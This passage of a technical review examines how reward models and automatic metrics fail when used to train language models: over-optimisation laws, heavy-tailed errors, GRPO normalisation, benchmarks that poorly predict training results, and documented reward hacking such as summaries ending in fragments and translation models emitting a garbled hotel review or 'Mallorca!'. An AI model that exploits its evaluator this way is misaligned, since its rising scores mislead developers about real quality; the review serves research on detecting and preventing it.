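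Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

One of their results does support ordinary validation. Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. The evidence was weak, and all the reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model. So held-out loss may be more useful for comparing versions of one reward model than for choosing between unrelated ones.

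Later work suggests that the rise and fall is more general than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that they over-optimise too. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

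Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for the highest gain that $n$ comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true quality is then at most

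$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\text{KL}},\ \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

The first limit is the normal-case formula for a perfect evaluator. The second exists because $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2n$. Once $D_{\text{KL}}$ exceeds $\log(1+2pn)$, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit.

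To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, far more than $\sqrt n$ (80.3%) but hardly more than $\log n$ (99.0%). The peak therefore rises slowly with more data. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 600 to 360,000, raises $\sqrt{\log n}$ by only 41%. The researchers only chose among or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs to be tested with actual training. The value of $p$ is also unknown in practice, so a developer cannot use the formula to decide when to stop.

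### Rare outputs with extreme scores

A correlation is an average over the starting policy's outputs, so an output that appears once in a billion samples has almost no effect on it, but training can make that output common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a KL penalty fails to prevent this. If the evaluator's score is $M = Q + X$, where $Q$ is true quality and $X$ is error, whether the penalty fails depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

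Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the evaluator adds an independent error that exceeds $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$ for $t \ge 1$. Nearly all the errors are small, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.985. Suppose a new policy matches the starting one, except that one answer in 100 has an error above 1,000 points. Its average score is 15 points higher and its average quality is the same, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. If scores were normally distributed, a policy with that KL divergence could raise its average score by at most 2.8 points.

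A still rarer error costs even less. If one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million points, the average score again rises by 15 points, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. In general, giving a total probability of $c/t$ to the outputs that score above $t$ raises the average score by roughly $c$ or more, at a cost of about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(M>t)}$$

nats. For a heavy-tailed score, this cost shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. If true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, such a policy is on average hardly better than the starting one. No ordinary validation would reveal the problem, since an error above 1,000 points occurs once in a billion outputs in the example.

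The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. It also does not apply to a score with a narrow fixed range, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed, with roughly normal scores on most of the text they tried. They also searched for inputs that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

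Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty works well if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, if quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that reward models' errors depend on quality.

An example from their paper shows how this can happen without heavy tails. Quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for answers whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality, and its scores have a correlation of 0.52 with quality. The answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with a large error. (With ever stricter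 selection the average rises again, but it approaches 1 rather than growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.)

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a correlation can guarantee if nothing is known about the shape of the errors. Their answer uses a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right)^2\right]$$

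For a language model that receives one score per finished answer, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the distributions of prompts and answers under the trained and starting policies. Rescale quality $Q$ and score $M$ so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation there. Then, for every policy $\pi$ that produces only answers the starting policy could also produce,

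$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[M] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

To prove the bound, we write the score as $M = rQ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ is the part of the score uncorrelated with quality, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average of $W$ under the new policy $\pi$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0-1)W]$, which is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Averaging the score under $\pi$ and rearranging gives the bound.

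Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare outputs that become common. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, although the second has the smaller KL divergence. The bound therefore does not guarantee an improvement for either policy, and in fact neither is better than the starting one.

The guarantee holds only near the starting policy. For the optimal policy in the normal case, whose average score has risen by $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, the chi-squared divergence is $e^{2D_{\text{KL}}}-1$. With a correlation of 0.6, the bound guarantees an improvement only up to 0.42 nats. A correlation of 0.9 extends this to 1.4 nats, and 0.99 to 2.8. Quality may well keep rising beyond these limits, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it. The correlation must also be measured on outputs of the policy that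 training starts from, whereas a WMT study uses the outputs of other systems.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising chi-squared divergence during training. They tested this penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human preferences. It led to higher true reward than the usual KL penalty on the policy's actions, and the results were often less sensitive to the penalty's strength. Because chi-squared divergence is hard to calculate directly, they trained a separate network to estimate it.

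### Score differences and the speed of learning

Reinforcement learning is affected by the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy and rank correlation don't measure. Suppose one evaluator scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers identically, but the second set of scores has 2,500 times the variance.

To see why this matters, give every answer $y$ its own adjustable number, or logit, which the softmax function converts into a probability $\pi(y)$. Let $\bar R$ be the policy's average reward. The derivative of $\bar R$ with respect to the logit of $y$ is $\pi(y)(R(y)-\bar R)$, so the squared length of the gradient is

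$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(R(y)-\bar R)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(R(y)-\bar R)^2 = \operatorname{Var}_\pi(R).$$

If the policy's answers all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and training is very slow. In the example, with three equally likely answers, the first evaluator's gradient is 50 times smaller. Shang and colleagues explain that Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). An accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. How much the rewards vary also depends on the policy, because an evaluator may separate one model's answers clearly and give another model's answers almost the same score.

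Multiplying every reward by 50 only partly solves the problem. The overall scale makes little difference when the reward is the only objective, because Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, adjusts its step size to the gradient, but it does matter when there is a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and three equally likely answers, the optimal policy raises the probability of the best answer from 33% to 37% under the first evaluator and to 99% under the second. Multiplying the rewards also doesn't remove differences in variance between prompts, so prompts whose answers get widely spread scores still have more influence on training.

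Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, removes these differences. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and replaces each reward with

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s},$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Both evaluators' scores then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the two have the same effect on training.

However, GRPO also magnifies meaningless differences. If all the answers in a group are equally good and the evaluator's scores differ only by noise, dividing by a tiny $s$ makes the noise as strong as a real difference in quality. Only exact ties prevent this, and neural evaluators rarely produce them.

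Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, show that meaningless differences between scores can be large even before GRPO normalizes them. They asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. In a group of Djokovic, Farah and three other correct names from the test, GRPO would turn Djokovic's score into 1.09 and Farah's into −1.40. The policy would learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah as strongly as it normally learns to prefer right answers to wrong ones.

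Reward model benchmarks mostly miss this because they compare a better answer with a worse one. Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring two probabilities, with a tolerance $\epsilon$ for small differences:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(R(a) > R(b)+\epsilon \,\big|\, a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|R(a)-R(b)| \le \epsilon \,\big|\, a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

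A reward model can provably order every unequal pair correctly and still give different scores to nearly all equally good answers. A reward needs variance, but that variance should arguably come from differences in quality.

Their remedy is to group scores that are probably equivalent. They score each answer four times, each time with a small random part of the reward model switched off, to roughly estimate the uncertainty in its score. Answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount go into one cluster, and each cluster's rank becomes the reward for all its members. If all the answers to a prompt fall into one cluster, they get equal rewards and the prompt has no effect on that training step.

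They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they found no significant decline in the other 14. But with only three runs per setting, a decline had to be very consistent to count as significant. In one of the 14, the average score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run went badly wrong. The method also needs settings tuned to each reward model, so the results are promising but don't yet justify using it without a trial run.

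### Errors that do no harm

Some of an evaluator's errors hardly affect training, and some even help it. Shang and colleagues explain this using a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, where training changes the logit of each answer $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)(R(y)-\bar R)$.

An error in an answer's reward is usually harmless if the reward stays below the policy's average. Training makes such an answer rarer whether its reward is slightly or far below that average. The exception is the best answer, which needs a high reward to become more common.

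An error on a very unlikely answer is also harmless, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. This is compatible with the heavy-tail theorem, in which the rarest outputs cause the damage, because that theorem concerns which policies exist, whereas Shang and colleagues analyse which ones training reaches in a limited time. Their proof requires the answer to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so a long run offers less protection.

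An evaluator's errors can even help training when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.08, so the logit of the best answer grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.08 = 0.011$ and that of the mediocre answer at $0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.44$. The mediocre answer soon has nearly all the probability, so the variance of the reward is almost zero and training stalls. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the best answer is the only one whose logit grows.

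Shang and colleagues prove that correctly rewarding a mediocre answer can delay the policy from finding the best answer for an arbitrarily long time, if the best answer is rare enough at the start of training. The proof assumes that raising the probability of one answer does not directly raise that of another. If the two answers are very similar, rewarding the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one.

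The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even when the evaluator ranks the best answer first. If a bad but common answer gets a middling reward, the policy can get stuck on it.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define a harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a wrongly ordered pair if the worse answer's reward is below the average reward for the policy's own answers to that prompt. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the evaluator passes if

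$$R(x,y_l) < \max\{R(x,y_w),\ \bar R(x)\}.$$

Estimating $\bar R(x)$ requires a few sampled answers per prompt (10 in the experiments), which takes much less compute than a training run. The result depends on the policy, unlike ordinary accuracy.

They checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted how much ArmoRM's score improved after training with each of the 13 reward models. The rank correlations and choices in the table are derived from their published results for each model.

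| Policy | Rank correlation, plain accuracy | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Gain with the top model by plain accuracy | Gain with the top model by harm-aware accuracy | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.187 | 2.187 | 2.257 |

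Choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave the best reward model for both Llama policies, made no difference for Qwen, and gave a slightly worse one for OLMo. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so even the improvement for Llama-3.2-1B could partly be luck. The conditions also favoured both measures, because Shang and colleagues calculated the measures on the training prompts and used ArmoRM for both the preference labels and the final scores.

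Harm-aware accuracy would not have shown that InternLM2-1.8B-Reward was a poor reward either. For Llama-3.2-1B, InternLM2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B both had an accuracy of 85.0%, but training with Skywork raised the ArmoRM score by 0.389, while training with InternLM2 lowered it by 1.945.

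## Quick tests of whether an evaluator will work as a reward

The surest way to find out whether an evaluator will work as a reward is to train a policy with it and have people judge the results. This takes a lot of compute, because a developer choosing among several evaluators needs at least one training run for each. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's account of how it trained a family of reasoning models, describes a run of about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. In such a run, the policy writes about 820,000 answers, each up to 12,000 tokens long. A reward model can score a benchmark of several thousand ready-made answers in minutes, so it would be very useful if such a benchmark could predict the outcome of a run.

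### Tuning translation systems to different metrics

Researchers in machine translation faced this choice long before reward models existed. The phrase-based systems of the 2000s scored each possible translation $y$ of a source $x$ by a weighted sum of features, such as how fluent it was according to a language model:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,h_k(x,y)$$

Developers tuned the weights $\lambda_k$ to maximize a metric, nearly always BLEU, on a development set. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned one system to many versions of four metrics and had people compare the translations. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, correlated well with human judgement, but people tended to prefer the systems tuned to BLEU or its close relative NIST. Cer and colleagues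 also found that tuning to a newer metric helped only if the system's features allowed it to produce what the metric rewarded.

In 2011, WMT ran a pilot "tunable metrics" task with the same design. Research teams each tuned the same Urdu–English system towards their own metric, and people compared the results. This is the purest form of the sure test, because only the metric differs between the systems. But one system and a handful of metrics were too few to show which quicker test would have predicted the winner.

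### Benchmarks that predict reranking better than training

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark for chatbot reward models called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part uses human votes between chatbot answers, and the other uses correct and incorrect answers to five standard tests. To find out which scores matter, they trained language models with different reward models and had users of a public comparison website vote on the answers. They trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses a fixed set of answers that the reward model has already ranked. The reward model therefore never scored the new kinds of answer that a policy develops during reinforcement learning, which is where over-optimisation begins.

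Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, with results from reranking and, separately, from reinforcement learning. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

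To test reranking, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then had 113 reward models pick the best answers. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results of their choices. This is strong evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reranker, with two reservations. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got most of the 16 right and left the reward models little to choose between.

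For reinforcement learning, they trained the same chat model with each of 17 reward models, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models had been trained on the same kind of prompts as the chat model and were built on models from the same Tulu series. These nine scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the chat models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tests. The best of these chat models was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

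Three reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately corrupted with reversed preference labels did much worse. The worst of them scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. This one run has a very large effect on any correlation. The table gives correlations, calculated from the published scores, between the PPO results and each of RewardBench 2, its predecessor RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and the best-of-16 results.

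| Quick test | All 17 runs | Without the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| PPE, correct answers | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Best-of-16 results | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Every test detects a completely broken reward model, but a developer could also do that by reading a few dozen of its scores. None of the tests helps much to rank the remaining 16 reward models.

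Much of the difficulty came from three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best best-of-16 results, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. A Tulu-based reward model with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs as two of them scored about four points lower on the benchmark, yet its policy reached 60.4. The Llama and Tulu models both derive from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch arose only in later training. Two more reward models had the right base model but were trained on a different set of prompts, and their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5.

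Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, but they tested only one policy and three mismatched runs, so this is more a warning than a rule. In Nvidia's recipe, the reward model came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the policies from the newer Qwen3 series, but training still raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, from 70.0 to 90.1. This may be because a much larger reward model handles unfamiliar answers better.

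The Nvidia team's comparison of model sizes supports that guess. They built four reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from the same data and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each. The smallest scored 92.0 on RewardBench and the largest 95.2, a gap a developer might ignore. The policy trained with the largest did best on ArenaHard after a correction for style, and it scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition than the policy trained with the smallest. The smallest reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and its policy learned to write them. Wang and colleagues report that a low RewardBench score usually meant a poorly aligned policy, but the highest score did not guarantee the best one. This fits the PPO runs and suggests using a benchmark to reject reward models rather than to rank the rest.

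### Two judges with the same score

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure among language-model judges that explain their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, which earned a reward of +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. Rewards climbed steadily with both judges, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

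Lai and colleagues think the explanation lies in the judges' reasons. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic answer to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. Its verdict still counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained with that judge can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair, then check whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B missed those reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B in 40%.

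They then compared two predictors of how well the policy would do, ordinary accuracy and the share of pairs in which the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right. The published correlations cover seven judges, and recalculating them without RRM-32B gives a different result.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons, all seven | Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B |
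|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Leaving out RRM-32B makes accuracy look like a quite respectable predictor rather than an almost useless one. Checking the reasons still predicts better in every row, but most of the contrast depends on that single judge. Unlike Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B was also built on an older generation of Qwen models than the policy. The collapse could therefore be another case of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found.

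Better evidence comes from judges that the researchers trained themselves, because this let them change the evaluator in a controlled way instead of relying on a correlation across assorted judges. They trained a smaller and a larger judge to give correct verdicts, and another of each size to give correct verdicts for the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, the two kinds were almost equally accurate (72.9% and 73.1% for the smaller judges, 75.5% and 76.3% for the larger ones). Policies trained with the judges that learned reasons scored about two points higher on average (59.7 instead of 57.6, and 61.7 instead of 59.4). The gain was uneven, and the policy trained with the smaller judge that learned reasons got worse at following precise instructions.

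The check is less reliable because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. Human annotators largely agreed with its grading, but they checked only 53 cases. A developer could avoid relying on Gemini 3 Pro for both steps by personally reading a hundred explanations from each judge. The check can't be used on an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number and gives no explanation to grade.

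### Ranking translations and training on the ranking

The GRPO algorithm compares each output with others for the same prompt, so it seems to need an evaluator that ranks well within a group. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built one for translation in *GRRM*. Their judge reads up to four translations of a source together, compares them in writing, then scores them all. They trained it to reproduce the correct order and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter translation model.

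Judges rank translations more accurately when they are given the whole group at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 70% when it was given them together. The difference was largest on a set of difficult idioms and slang, at 51% and 89%. Judges that scored translations separately often gave several of them the same top mark. These ties count as errors in this test, and in GRPO they give the policy nothing to learn from.

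The paper also lets readers compare ranking accuracy with training results. The table covers translation from English, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the trained policies. Random ordering would get 43.8% in the ranking test.

| Reward | Ranking accuracy, English–Chinese | Score after training, English–Chinese | Score after training, English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
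| None (starting policy) | – | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Reward model trained on preference pairs | 66.5% | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| CometKiwi | 66.5% | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Judge scoring one translation at a time | 39.4% | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Judge scoring the group together | 62.1% | 87.9 | 83.9 |

(The ranking figure for CometKiwi belongs to a larger version than the one used in training.)

The ranking test correctly identified the worst reward. But the ordinary reward model, which ranked English–Chinese translations better than the group judge did, was almost useless as a reward for that language pair. The policy had learned to answer in English when asked to translate into another language, and the reward model did not penalise this enough. The judge that scored one translation at a time had the same flaw in an extreme form. The ranking test could not reveal this flaw because its translations came from competent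 systems that all wrote in the requested language.

Gehrmann ran a 2022 version of CometKiwi, with only 550 million parameters, on a reward model benchmark. The task was to choose the better of two translations whose human ratings were close. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B, the two best language models in the original comparison. From English into German, CometKiwi scored 68%, GPT-4o 61% and Aya Expanse 69%. CometKiwi was much weaker on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese.

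Gehrmann argued that developers of reward models had overlooked a good baseline, and the result supports this for translation out of English. It is little evidence about training, because the pairs contain the mistakes of finished translation systems, and no policy had yet been able to search for translations that CometKiwi overrates. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a small CometKiwi was a usable reward. It also improved Chinese–English translation from 85.5 to 88.8, even though this was one of its weakest directions on Gehrmann's benchmark. Its results out of English, where it had done best, were well below those of the group judge.

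### How little a few training runs can prove

Researchers validate a quick test by correlating its scores with the results of training, and each training run adds only one point to the correlation. The uncertainty is easy to calculate. For jointly normal variables, an approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ observed over $n$ runs is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

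| Number of evaluators | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 13 | −0.07 to 0.82 |
| 17 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| 113 | 0.35 to 0.63 |

With 17 runs, an observed correlation of 0.5 could come from a test that predicts almost nothing or from one that predicts very well. The best-of-16 correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models has a much narrower interval, from 0.82 to 0.91, because reranking requires no training and so allows many more comparisons. These intervals understate the uncertainty in new situations. All 17 PPO runs started from the same policy, so they don't show how the results would vary with a different one.

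*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asks reward models to choose between two good answers, only one of which suits a particular user's stated needs. The paper reports that this benchmark predicts the results of reranking and training much better than earlier personalised benchmarks do. Its rank correlation with the outcome of PPO training was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rivals. But the comparison covers only six reward models, and ranking six models at random would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

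Ma and colleagues defend their rankings on the grounds that each benchmark score rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the individual scores precise, but the rankings still cover only six reward models. One of the smaller models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, came last on the benchmark and scored below chance in one area. Yet it was the second-best of the six both as a reranker and as a reward, where it scored 0.329 against the winner's 0.333. The policy had only 500 million parameters, and its results varied widely. With one reward model, its score rose from 0.148 to 0.361 on lifestyle questions and fell from 0.138 to 0.022 on questions about society. With only one run per reward model, we can't tell how much of this would happen again.

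Who judges the trained policies also matters. Cer and colleagues, the WMT pilot, and Frick and colleagues used human judges. The newer studies mostly used automatic tests or language-model judges, so a quick test that predicts their results may partly predict what another evaluator scores highly.

### Making a quick test more predictive

Three choices make a quick test more like using the evaluator as a reward. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and none of them replaces a trial run.

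**Samples from the policy make a better test.** In the results of Ma and colleagues, one test predicted how reward models would rank after PPO better than their benchmark did. Each reward model chose among 16 answers from the untrained policy, and the ranking based on those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking after PPO. Six reward models are still very few, but a random ranking would do this well less than 1% of the time. Using the policy's own answers also prevents an evaluator from succeeding by recognising the style of different models, a problem that the JETTS study noted in RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the outputs of the model they were built on, and this preference has less influence on the comparison when every answer comes from the same policy. The policy's samples are also needed to calculate reward variance and harm-aware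 accuracy.

A developer can't tell from samples of the starting policy how training will change it. In the PPO experiment of Malik and colleagues, the 16 answers came from the same model they then trained, and the three Llama-based reward models still looked best. In the study by Ma and colleagues, reranking with internlm2-20b-reward raised the policy's average score from 0.136 to 0.179, but training with it lowered the score to 0.077. A developer should therefore add the kinds of output that a policy might drift towards, ideally taken from an earlier training run that went wrong. For translation, these include text in the wrong language, copies of the source and padded sentences. If the evaluator ranks any of them above an honest but mediocre translation, it is not ready to be a reward.

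**Testing several candidates per prompt** shows whether the evaluator can pick out the best one and whether it gives many of them the same score, as the separate judges did in the translation study. A single pair reveals much less about either. The prompts need to be hard enough for the candidates to differ in quality, or the test will measure mostly noise. It is less clear that four ready-made answers predict success as a reward better than two. RewardBench uses pairs and RewardBench 2 mostly uses groups of four, yet their scores for the 17 reward models correlated at 0.97.

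**The test should copy the intended training set-up**, including the prompts, answer format and scoring instructions. This recommendation has the most direct support, from the matched PPO runs and from Nvidia. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used a subset of the reward model's own prompts. Seemingly minor settings can matter just as much. A reward model they built on Qwen3-14B scored 46.4 on RewardBench with "thinking" mode on and 91.7 with it off.

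If the best published reward model comes from a different lineage than the policy, Malik and colleagues recommend copying its training recipe instead of using the finished model. The developer would train a new reward model from the policy's own base model on the published preference data. This takes far less compute than a series of failed reinforcement learning runs, although it gives up whatever advantage a larger reward model might have.

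The quick tests can reduce a long list of evaluators to two or three. The developer can then train with each of those on a small scale and have people compare the outputs. The trial runs need to be long enough to reveal a collapse in training. The Nvidia team's run with its smallest reward model and one common choice of settings produced its best policy at step 350 and later collapsed, so a 200-step trial would probably have looked like a success.

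## What goes wrong in training, and how to notice it

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy learns to exploit its evaluator. The reward keeps rising, so the reward curve looks the same as in a successful run. In most documented cases, the evaluator had done well in validation, and the policy exploited it with outputs that were rare in the validation data.

### From BLEU to speech quality

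*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early, mild case involving BLEU. The developers of the system that replaced Google's phrase-based translation refined the trained model by reinforcement learning, with a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. This raised BLEU but not human ratings. People judged the new system much better than the old one, with roughly 60% fewer errors on several language pairs, but little of that improvement came from the BLEU reward.

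The damage was easier to see in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). The model's reward came from ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Human raters scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human summaries | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
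| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward tended to end its summaries in fragments. Its summary of one motor-racing report trailed off into stray words and full stops, yet scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. Training on both the reward and the imitation objective lost a little under half of the ROUGE gain, but people liked the resulting summaries best, though only by a small margin.

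Other summarisers trained with such rewards also did well with human raters. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with a reward for covering important information and another based on whether one text follows logically from another. Raters preferred its summaries to those of an earlier system for relevance and readability. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) reports the same result against the same system, but it also used a different design that selects sentences and then rewrites them, so the reward may not explain the improvement.

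Neural metrics can also reward text that has nothing to do with the source. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on one metric at a time. When they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to translate hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same garbled hotel review. BLEURT gave this text 0.90 even when the reference translation was the letter "a". The model's training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such a text easy to discover. A German–English model trained on BARTScore, another neural metric, learned to write "Mallorca!" over and over.

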